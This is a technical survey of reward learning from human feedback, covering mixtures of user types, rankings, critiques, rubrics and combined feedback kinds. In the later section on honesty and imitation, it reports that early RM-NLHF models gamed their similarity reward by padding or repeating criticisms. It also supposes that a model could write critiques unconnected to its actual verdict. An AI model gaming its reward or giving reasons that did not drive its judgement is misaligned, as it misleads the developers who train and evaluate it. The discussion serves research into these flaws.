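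A learner needs an abstain option to distinguish random answers from hidden ties, because repeating questions cannot separate the two. It also needs repeated questions, because it cannot tell from abstentions alone whether the remaining disagreement will last. Saravanan and colleagues derive bounds that require 16 times as many repeated pairs as answers with an abstain option. The learner can count abstentions directly, but has to infer τ from how answers vary together.

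Each cause of differing answers calls for a different response. The learner should average out random answers, personalise when people persistently disagree, and ask further questions when people have no clear preference. In simulations, a learner with only anonymous comparisons chose among these responses little better than chance. It chose reliably only when it also had repeated answers and abstentions. The simulated users followed the theory exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that the method is useful with real people. Persistent disagreement may also have a trivial cause, such as two readings of the same instructions.

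### Tests with simulated users

To learn a mixture from data, Chidambaram and colleagues adapted DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with one copy of the language model for each type, and assume that all types are equally common.
2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well each model predicts that user's answers.
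3. Train each model on everyone's answers, giving each user's answers a weight equal to that probability, and update the estimated share of each type.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The team first tested this on 990 short descriptions of behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy", each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Of the simulated users, 30% had one set of weights on the traits, 30% had exactly opposite weights and 40% had unrelated weights. Each user made one choice from two or three descriptions. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted new choices.

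| Training | First group | Opposite group | Unrelated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing from three options improved accuracy for the two opposite groups, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the third. Weighted by group size, accuracy was 60.4% with choices from three, compared with 58.0% for both choices from two and a single model. This closed only a small part of the gap to the 74.4% reached when the types were known. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in each choice from three, rather than from better identification of the groups.

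Even these figures overstate how well the mixtures would work in a chatbot, because the researchers evaluated each group with whichever trained model suited it best. A chatbot would first have to work out which model suits its user.

The second test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 users, who each answered 32 plain comparisons. Having so many linked answers should have made identification much easier. But the mixture's accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares of users, was 74.2%, compared with 73.9% for a single model. Even separate models trained with known countries reached only 74.8%, so identification was not the obstacle here. The mixture did separate preferred from rejected answers by wider margins. But these users apparently differed too little for a more complex model to predict much better, so the justification claim still had little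 support.

### How many options a ranking needs

A ranking links more comparisons to one person than a single choice does. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) consider a fixed list of items that each type of person can score in any way. They prove that even rankings cannot always identify a mixture of k types if they cover 2k − 1 items or fewer, so three items are not always enough for two types.

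In a simple example based on the construction in their proof, passengers in two towns rank drives A, B and C, and none of them has a preference between B and C.

| | Share of passengers | Chance of ranking A first |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1, first type | 70% | 40% |
| Town 1, second type | 30% | 80% |
| Town 2, first type | 20% | 20% |
| Town 2, second type | 80% | 60% |

In both towns, A comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Each of the six possible rankings is as common in one town as in the other, so the learner couldn't tell which town it is in, however many rankings it collected. Rankings of three drives can show that a mixture exists, as they did for the cautious and hurried passengers, without showing which mixture it is.

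The impossibility result can undermine conclusions drawn from real data. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that sorted voters into four blocs according to how they ranked five candidates. With four blocs, the result applies whenever there are fewer than eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

Four items are enough for two types. People don't have to rank all of them, as Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show. Any of the following also identifies a mixture of two types:

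- everyone's top three, in order
- the top two, in order, from some people and plain comparisons from others
- choices of a favourite from sets of two, three and four items

The top two choices alone are not enough, but Zhao and Xia show that a learner can combine short answers of different kinds instead of asking everyone for a long ranking.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, brought these ideas to robots. They assume M linear rewards and ask people to rank K trajectories at a time. For identification they rely on another result by Zhao and colleagues, which guarantees that rankings identify almost every mixture if

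M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means a factorial. Two rewards need K = 6, since (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and 2! = 2. With K = 8, the formula allows six rewards. "Almost every" means that a mixture drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

Chidambaram and colleagues require only three options because they assume a linear reward. The same weights then determine the score of every option, so each new set of three adds evidence about them. When each type can instead give any score to each item, answers about one set of items give no information about other items, so the set has to be large. Myers and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but the condition they borrow doesn't use that assumption. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Four items are enough for two types even without linearity, so six is a safe choice but not the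 minimum. A ranking of three options includes a choice of the best, so it also identifies the weights when the conditions of the 2012 theorem hold.

Ranking six trajectories takes people about as much work as ten comparisons, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that rankings may take too long when there are many types. Their method also requires the number of types to be set in advance, though they suggest fitting the model with several numbers and seeing which works best.

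The method was tested on a simulated spacecraft and on recordings of a robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves. Across 100 pairs of simulated users, the error of a model with two rewards fell over the course of 15 rankings. The typical error of a model with one reward hardly changed, and its average error grew, because some pairs of users had weights so far apart that one reward could match neither user.

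Choosing ranking queries by information gain also helped. For the spacecraft, this method needed about 35% less data than random selection to predict rankings equally well, and about 60% less than volume removal, which did worse than random.

The team then ran two studies with people:

- For the spacecraft, 24 people ranked flights. Before each ranking, they received an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the learner did not know which.
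- For the banana, 26 people took part in pairs. The robot's three shelves each had a drawback, such as too little room, and the learner did not know which of the two people had answered.

In both studies, one type supplied an average of 60% of the answers and the other supplied 40%. When queries were chosen by information gain, the spacecraft task needed 9 or 10 queries to match the final performance of 15 random ones, and the banana task needed about 10% less data. Every query was a ranking of six options, so the studies show how to choose rankings but don't test whether rankings are better than linked comparisons.

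### Preferences that change with the situation

Recording who gave each answer does not help if one person's preferences change, like those of the driver who loses patience behind a slow car. In the study of reward dynamics by Basu and colleagues, each passenger has several modes, such as calm and rushed, and each mode has its own linear reward. What the passenger has just experienced affects the next mode:

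P(next mode is j) ∝ Gᵢⱼ × exp(uⱼ · Φ)

Φ is the list of features of the previous stretch of driving, and the weights uⱼ measure how strongly those features favour mode j. Gᵢⱼ is the designer's estimate of how readily people switch from mode i to mode j. If Gᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ, the passenger never changes mode.

Suppose the calm mode has the cautious passenger's weights, the rushed mode has the hurried passenger's, and the designer considers every switch equally likely. Another car cuts in, which makes uⱼ · Φ larger by 2 for the rushed mode than for the calm one. The passenger is then in the rushed mode with probability 0.88 and chooses B over A 32% of the time. After a courteous manoeuvre that makes uⱼ · Φ larger by 2 for the calm mode instead, the passenger chooses B 68% of the time. If both situations are equally common, the choices split evenly overall, and a learner that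 ignores the situation treats a predictable change as noise.

To learn the modes and the switches between them, Basu and colleagues use hierarchical queries. Each has three parts:

1. The person watches a short drive in traffic, which sets the initial mode.
2. They compare two ways of continuing that drive.
3. They compare two ways of continuing the drive they chose.

The two answers have four possible combinations, the same as two unrelated comparisons, but the learner also gets a record of the situation before each answer. Because it doesn't observe the mode, it adds up the probabilities of the answers over all possible sequences of modes. The researchers have no proof that these queries identify the rewards and the switches, and rely on experiments instead.

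In simulations with five driving features and two modes, the learner approached the true weights even when users made mistakes, but it learned what triggers a switch between modes more slowly than the rewards. The simulations ran for hundreds of queries, and in one case 2,000, far more than most passengers would answer.

In the study with ten people, the researchers made a shared estimate from 50 hierarchical queries and then adapted it to each person. Participants rated drives from their two learned rewards above drives from altered or random weights. However, the two rewards were very similar, and the situation did not significantly affect which one participants rated higher. The researchers suggest that safe, legal driving leaves little room for variation and that a simulator may not make people angry or frustrated. The ratings support using learned weights but don't show that each person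 needs two sets.

### One model for people who disagree

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows why the learner needs to know about differences between users even when one chatbot serves them all. A company may have to use a single chatbot because it can't tell users apart or because it wants the same standard of truth or safety for everyone.

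Some researchers argue that a single model should maximise the average reward across types of people. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of each type's reward, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards fits the data equally well. That constant can change the result of a rule such as maximising the lowest reward of any type, but it does not change how responses rank by average reward. However, the same researchers prove that no method can, in general, learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons.

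In one of their examples, three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Two of the three types slightly prefer medium to short, and the third strongly prefers short. If people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium beats short 50.3% of the time, and by symmetry it beats long equally often. Ordinary DPO therefore favours the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward. DPO ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives in the data, so its ranking can also change with the alternatives people see. In a reanalysis of 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys, changing the alternatives could alter the ranking in about 20% of cases.

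Knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person makes an approximate correction possible. From such pairs, the learner can estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies across people. If d is the average difference and V its variance, then

P(first preferred) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the Bradley–Terry curve. For short against medium, d is 0.33 and V is 3.56. Without the correction, the formula predicts that people choose short 58% of the time. With it, the prediction is 51%, much closer to the true 49.7%. In a small simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that had a low average reward, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average.

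An exact method needs more information. Suppose one person of each type answers every question, and the learner keeps only the unanimous answers. For short against medium, the probability that all three choose short is 0.27 × 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.069, and the probability that all three choose medium is 0.025. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous answers. This is exactly σ(1), where 1 is the sum of the three reward differences (−1 + 3 − 1), so the learner can divide by three to get their average.

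This method is consistent, meaning that it finds the best model given unlimited data, but in this example it discards more than 90% of the questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly, such as DPO, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types and Bradley–Terry answers, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the model's probabilities must ignore every question on which people disagree.

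They tested the unanimous-answer method on an eight-billion-parameter language model, with three simulated types of people who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively. The table shows how often the results ranked new pairs of responses in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training data | Separate reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Each question answered by a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
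| Unanimous answers only | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The researchers generated new answers to each question until all three types agreed, so these figures leave out the cost of the discarded answers. With real people, that cost could easily outweigh a gain of about four percentage points.

The recommended alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the average to label data for a single chatbot. This method uses every answer and is consistent, though it requires training and storing several reward models. The more complex reward model is useful here even though everyone gets the same chatbot, and people only have to answer plain comparisons. But the learner has to know each person's type or be able to infer it.

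A company might also care more about the group it serves worst than about the average. Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimise the largest regret of any type of user. Regret is the difference between two rewards for the same type, so arbitrary constants cancel. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced the largest regret from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data and from 3.18 to 1.73 on the opinion polls. The mixture had barely improved the prediction of choices on the polls, but it clearly helped the users whom a single model served worst.

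## Written explanations as training data for reward models

A written explanation, or critique, may show why someone preferred one chatbot response to another, which a comparison alone doesn't. A generative reward model can be trained on critiques because it writes critiques itself, but it isn't obvious how to use them to train a reward model that outputs only a score.

### A critique before the verdict

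A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique of both, and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B". In symbols,

P(critique, verdict) = P(critique) × P(verdict | critique)

where every probability also depends on the prompt and the responses. To train a chatbot with such verdicts, engineers can run a tournament among, say, eight responses to one prompt and convert the final ranks into rewards between 0 and 1.

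Most generative reward models learn from ordinary comparisons by trial and error. The model writes several assessments of each pair, and training raises the probability of those whose verdict matches the human's choice. But because there are only two possible verdicts, an assessment with a useless critique still reaches the right one about half the time. Suppose 60% of assessments contain a sound critique and reach the right verdict nine times in ten, while the other 40% contain a bad critique and are right half the time. Then 27% of the rewarded assessments contain a bad critique, and training reinforces them too. A correct answer to a maths problem is much better evidence of sound reasoning, because it is hard to reach by luck.

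In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They used HelpSteer3, where people had explained their preferences in writing. They counted a critique as flawed if it shared too few main arguments with the human's, so a critique that found a different but real fault would also count as flawed. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a generative reward model with seven billion parameters.

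*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred response B to response A and gave four reasons, including that A never names the product and exceeds the length limit. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, but o3-mini's matched none and included praise for B's emoji. The best of 19 language models recovered only about 40% of the reasons that people gave.

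### Rewarding critiques that resemble human ones

The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, RM-NLHF for short, also rewards the critique. It works as follows:

1. The reward model writes eight assessments of each pair of responses.
2. If the pair has a human critique, another language model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the decisive arguments in the human critique and in each generated one, and counts the matches.
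3. An assessment earns 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the verdict is right and the critiques are similar enough.
4. A second model, MetaRM, learns to predict this reward from the prompt, the responses and the generated critique, without seeing the human critique.
5. For pairs without a human critique, MetaRM's prediction determines the bonus.

The measure of similarity is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of generated arguments that match) with recall (the share of human arguments matched):

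F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human makes two arguments and the model makes three. If only one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, which is too low for the bonus because it requires an F1 above 0.5. With two matches, F1 would be 0.8.

The human critique serves as a reference for checking generated critiques. The team labelled 49 generated critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini agreed with 49% of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 86% when it compared them with the human critiques. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, agreement rose from 73% to 92%. So the human critiques contained information that these models did not reliably infer on their own, although 49 examples is a small sample.

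The training data contained 164,062 comparisons, and 36,255 of them (22%) had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for models built on the same seven-billion-parameter language model.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model without further training | 52.1% |
| RM-R1, trained on verdicts | 57.6% |
| RRM, trained on verdicts | 59.0% |
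| Trained on verdicts, same data as RM-NLHF | 61.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the model's seven scores average 63.4%. The reward for critiques therefore added about 1.9 points, not 3.2. Most of RM-NLHF's lead over RM-R1 and RRM remains without the critiques, so it must come from other differences, such as the training data.

The effect on a chatbot was larger. Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with RM-NLHF and another with the verdict-only model, then had four language models judge their responses to difficult prompts. The RM-NLHF chatbot won 52% of the time and lost 39%. Its responses tended to be shorter, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the result.

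MetaRM mattered because so few pairs had critiques. In a smaller experiment, the team hid half of HelpSteer3's critiques, and MetaRM made up for nearly all of the resulting drop in performance. Giving the bonus only to pairs with critiques did worse than ignoring critiques, perhaps because equally good assessments then earned different rewards on different pairs. MetaRM also had to keep learning during training because the reward model's critiques changed, and freezing it lowered scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

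### Turning critiques into rubrics

RM-NLHF reduces a whole critique to a single number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to keep more of its content by turning it into a rubric, a short list of specific claims that a good critique of these two responses should make. One claim might be that response B gets a multiplication wrong. The method has five parts:

1. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the human critiques into rubrics.
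2. A smaller model learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and responses alone. Another learns to check a critique against a rubric and label each claim as matched, missing or contradicted.
3. The reward model earns 1 for a right verdict, plus up to 0.5 for the critique.
4. If all eight assessments of a pair reach the wrong verdict, the reward model revises one of them with the help of the rubric and the labels, but without seeing the right answer. A revision that reaches the right verdict replaces the original, so training has a success to learn from.
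5. The rubric writer keeps learning. It earns more when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with right verdicts. For pairs with human critiques, its scores should also rank the generated critiques as the human-based rubric does.

With m matched, u missing and e contradicted claims, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three claims, misses one and contradicts one scores 6/9 = 0.67. If its verdict is correct, its total reward is 1.33. Contradicting a claim lowers the score more than leaving it out.

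Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 (20%) had critiques from HelpSteer3. They trained two language models, with four and twelve billion parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks, most of which were also used to test RM-NLHF. The lower four rows of the table show the results of removing one part of the method at a time.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
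| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF's method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without revised assessments | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH without a reward for critiques | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH with critique rewards and revisions only where human critiques exist | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH with a rubric writer that stops learning early | 66.2% | 66.7% |

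EnGRICH gained about three points over training on verdicts. RM-NLHF's method gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other, so its earlier gain of 1.9 points did not carry over to these models and this smaller dataset. A team with a competing method did the rerun, but used the same data and training settings for both methods.

The baselines also included the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons match human ones. It needs a human critique for every pair, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs that had one. On the smaller model it still scored 65.9%, the same as verdict-only training on all 60,000 pairs. This could mean that one comparison with a critique is as useful as several without, but nobody tested whether verdict-only training on the same 12,000 pairs would have done just as well.

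### Human text, generative form and computation

The last row of the EnGRICH table makes it harder to credit the gain to the human critiques. In that row, the rubric writer learned from human critiques at the start and then stopped learning, and the result was close to that of training on verdicts only. Most of the gain therefore depended on the later learning. For four fifths of the data, that learning used only the correctness of verdicts; the other fifth still supplied human-based rankings.

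A more direct test used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, starting with the first 3,000. But more critiques also meant more help from Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model, and without critiques the rubric writer and the checker received no initial training from it. A better control would have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same pairs without seeing any human critique.

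The effect of the generative form is even harder to isolate, because every version in both ablation studies writes a critique. Wang and colleagues compare their models with reward models that output a score. Four of these scoring models, with eight to 70 billion parameters, averaged between 65.7% and 71.8%. All three eight-billion-parameter models beat the seven-billion-parameter RM-NLHF, but the 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF reached 73.0% and beat the 70-billion-parameter model. The team concludes that generative models benefit more from size. However, the scoring models had different base models and training data. When Liu and colleagues trained a single family of scoring models on the same comparisons, they found steady gains from size.

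Writing a critique also takes more computation than producing a single score. All the generative models do this extra computation when used, so it can't explain the differences between them. In training, RM-NLHF took 26% longer per step than verdict-only training for the smaller model and 17% longer for the larger one, even with some of the work running in parallel. EnGRICH also took longer than verdict-only training. Neither team gave the verdict-only version the extra time, so training it for longer might recover part of the gain.

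The gains from critiques are small compared with those from pretraining. GPT-5, without specific training as a reward model, averaged 74.6% on RM-NLHF's benchmarks, more than the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 164,062 comparisons. The complex model exists before anyone writes a critique, and people's explanations adjust how it judges. That is not enough to justify using a complex model, which would require the explanations to make it better than a simpler alternative.

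### Feedback on attributes and passages

People can give more detail without writing a whole critique. An early example for language models, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues, used labels for types of error on passages shorter than a sentence. If a long answer contains one wrong date, a comparison lowers the score of the entire answer, while a label on the date shows where the error is. Such labels can directly train a model to score each passage, which comparisons of whole answers can do only indirectly.

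Another approach scores each response on several named attributes and combines the scores with weights. Suppose one response scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for politeness, and another scores 0 and 2. With weights of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on politeness, the accurate response's total reward is higher by 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose it 73% of the time. Swapping the weights reverses the prediction without any retraining. Wang and colleagues argue that this works well when the criteria are clear in advance, as in checking whether a database query is valid and fast. For open conversation or role-play, nobody can list the right attributes and weights for every prompt.

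Current rubric methods write new criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed list. Li and colleagues describe another 2026 system, Rubric-ARM, that alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge, with the correctness of verdicts as the only training signal. Rubric-ARM still needs both models after training, whereas EnGRICH discards its rubric writer. Rubrics don't require human explanations, because a learner can adopt this more complex structure with plain comparisons and a pretrained model. The benefit of adding human critiques therefore has to be demonstrated.

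### Inferences that people can edit

A learner can write an explanation and let people correct it, instead of asking them to write one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do this for individual preferences. They begin with a language model that represents each option, such as a film, as a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear reward on that list would have 4,096 weights, far too many to learn from one person's choices.

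Their method first prompts a language model for reasons someone might choose either option in 100 sample pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity. The language model compares options on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these comparisons into scores. A regression then finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best predicts each dimension's scores, so the person's reward has only ten weights.

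After each choice, the person sees what the learner would infer from it, for example "You love emotional depth". They can keep or remove each statement in one version, or change it to one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love", in another. The learner averages these answers into a first guess at the weights and balances that guess against the choices.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the team measured how well the learner predicted choices it was not trained on. The first row of the table compares the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. The other two rows compare editing with no editing, both with the named dimensions.

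| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| People keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points, not significant |
| People choose among five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The largest gain came from the named dimensions, which the language model produced without help from participants. But the names may not be essential. Ten directions chosen only because options vary most along them predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions for films, though less well for dilemmas.

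The gains from editing also depended on how heavily the learner weighted the edits. The table uses settings that the team tuned after the live experiment, on other participants. With the original settings, only one of the four gains was significant, at 1.8 points for people who kept or removed inferences about dilemmas. The advantage of editing faded as the learner received more choices.

In every condition, people preferred the profiles that included their edits, even for films in the keep-or-remove version, where the edits did not improve predictions. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation has made a reward model more accurate. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that richer answers call for more complex models. Wojtowicz and colleagues used language to cut a model from 4,096 weights to ten, and the editable reward was still linear.

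### Cost, honesty and imitation

Both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use critiques collected by an earlier project. Neither reports how long a critique takes to write, and both compare methods on the same number of pairs, not the same amount of human time. An annotator who spends several minutes writing an explanation could have compared many more pairs in that time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that splitting reasons into separate points adds little work, but that applies to annotators who already write reasons. EnGRICH's best justification for the extra time is that a rubric writer trained on 12,000 critiques can produce rubrics for any number of other pairs.

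A more serious doubt is whether explanations give the true reason for a choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps. Some then praised the rejected response for details found only in it, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice.

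The page did not show both responses again, which made the swap harder to spot. The experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation is weak evidence of what decided a choice, though it doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices are false. The choices themselves may also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

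How much this matters depends on the subject. If an annotator points out a wrong date, the remark is useful whether or not it decided their choice, because anyone can check it. But a remark that a poem feels cold is true only if the annotator reacted that way. Critiques also reflect only the views of the group that wrote them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not suit people from other regions or cultures, and a reward model that learns to repeat them could hide the disagreements that a mixture model tries to represent.

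Finally, a model may learn to sound like a human critic without judging any better. Early versions of RM-NLHF exploited the similarity measure. When the measure counted only recall, the model listed as many criticisms as possible. After the team switched to F1, the model learned in long training runs to repeat the same criticism, so the team told GPT-5-mini to score repetitive critiques zero. The final model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model, but the wider vocabulary could also be imitation.

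Using the critiques to revise responses gives better evidence. The team had both reward models criticise the same pairs of responses, which RM-NLHF had selected, and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write an improved response by making only the changes that the critique called for. With RM-NLHF's critiques, 87.2% of the resulting computer programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only model's. On maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. RM-NLHF's critiques would be unlikely to fix more programs if they merely sounded human.

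A model may write a useful critique without basing its verdict on it. Both methods reward a right verdict and a good critique together, but neither checks that the verdict depends on the critique. A model could recognise the better response from its style, then write the criticisms that people usually make of the worse one. Researchers could test this by replacing the critique with one that favours the other response and seeing whether the verdict changes.

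## Combining kinds of feedback and modelling human error

On one trip, a passenger might compare two drives, rate a third, take the wheel to show what they want, and hit the brake. All of this is evidence about the reward, but to combine it, the learner needs an answer model for each kind of feedback. If one of those models is wrong, more feedback of that kind can make the learned reward worse.

### Every answer as a noisy choice

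Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. Because the reward scores only trajectories, a grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory. The probability of option c is then

P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. If the options are two drives, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

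| What the person does | Options | Trajectory for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two drives | The two drives | The drive itself |
| Demonstrates a drive | Every drive they could have given | The drive itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping at that moment or carrying on |
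| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any movement that fits the instruction |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | What the robot did or what the person expected |

The formula also covers evidence that people give unintentionally. For example, a robot that enters a room and finds an untrodden carpet can infer that people have chosen to walk around it.

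In a comparison, the learner picks the options. For most other kinds of feedback it has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. Suppose a hurried passenger is too nervous to overtake when driving. When demonstrating a drive, this passenger can only choose between B, which stays well behind the slow car, and D, which follows it closely, and will choose B 62% of the time. A learner that assumes the passenger chose among all four drives treats each demonstration of B as 2.7 times as likely to come from a cautious passenger as from a hurried one, when the correct factor is 1.3. After three demonstrations of B, it favours the wrong candidate by 20 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1.

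Summing over every possible drive is also impractical when the reward is a neural network. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead assume that a good demonstration is better than anything the machine itself does, and a bad one worse. With small amounts of simulated feedback, their method clearly outperformed the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and then refining the result with comparisons. But this assumption can fail too. In one task the team had to drop the part about bad demonstrations, because the machine could easily do just as badly. The assumption would also fail if the machine became better than its teacher.

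### Multiplying a comparison by a rating

If the answers are independent once we know the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. A rating needs a different formula, since it is not a choice between drives. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a standard model in which the person has cutpoints along the reward scale, and the rating depends on which cutpoints the drive appears to exceed. For the lowest rating, "bad",

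P("bad") = σ(t − R)

where t is the cutpoint between "bad" and the next rating. Suppose t is 1.5, β is 1, and the passenger says that B is better than A and that A is bad.

| Candidate | Reward of A | P("B is better") | P("A is bad") | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Hurried | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

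The comparison alone would have left the cautious candidate at 0.49. The rating raises this to 0.58, but only under two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the learner uses the correct cutpoint. A cautious passenger who rates strictly, with a cutpoint of 3.5, would call even B, their favourite, bad 73% of the time. A learner still using 1.5 would count this rating as evidence for the hurried candidate over the cautious one by a factor of 1.9, when the correct factor is 1.2.

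The other assumption is that the two answers are independent. Someone who has just said that B is better than A may rate A lower to be consistent. The rating then repeats the comparison, and multiplying their likelihoods counts the same evidence twice.

### Six kinds of feedback from simulated people

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and highway driving. A program simulated the human answers, 10,000 of each kind.

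| Kind | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of a trained expert |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given clip |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar moments |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Noise harmed descriptions less than it harmed ratings and comparisons. In a preliminary test with one running robot, corrections were the weakest kind of feedback, and combinations without them did better. With 10,000 answers, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. With fewer answers, comparisons still worked relatively well, while results from ratings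 and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test with fewer answers put ratings and descriptions at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the team had computed the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset.

It is not surprising that descriptions did well, since each one gave the learner a nearly exact reward for one kind of moment, whereas a comparison gave it at most one bit about two whole clips. But few people could state the average reward of a set of joint angles. The experiment also matched the number of answers without matching the effort they required, and 10,000 expert demonstrations would take people a huge amount of work.

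Averaging the six learned rewards matched the best single kind of feedback for the running robot, but did no better than a typical single kind for a walking robot. All six rewards used the same type of neural network, so the experiment can't show whether richer feedback would justify a larger one.

### What four kinds reveal together

Baur and colleagues learn one reward from all the feedback instead of averaging separate rewards. Their network estimates the reward for each situation and the uncertainty of that estimate. It is trained to make all the answers probable at once, using a separate answer model for each kind of feedback. The assumed β and cutpoints indirectly determine how much a demonstration counts relative to a rating, so nobody has to set this directly. All the feedback was simulated, and in the main tests the learner's assumptions about noise were correct.

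In a small grid world, each kind of feedback left a different gap:

- Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path and almost nothing elsewhere.
- Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overvalue squares that many routes happened to cross.
- Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings.
- Stop signals, where a supervisor halts the machine after too many mistakes, marked the squares to avoid without showing where to go.

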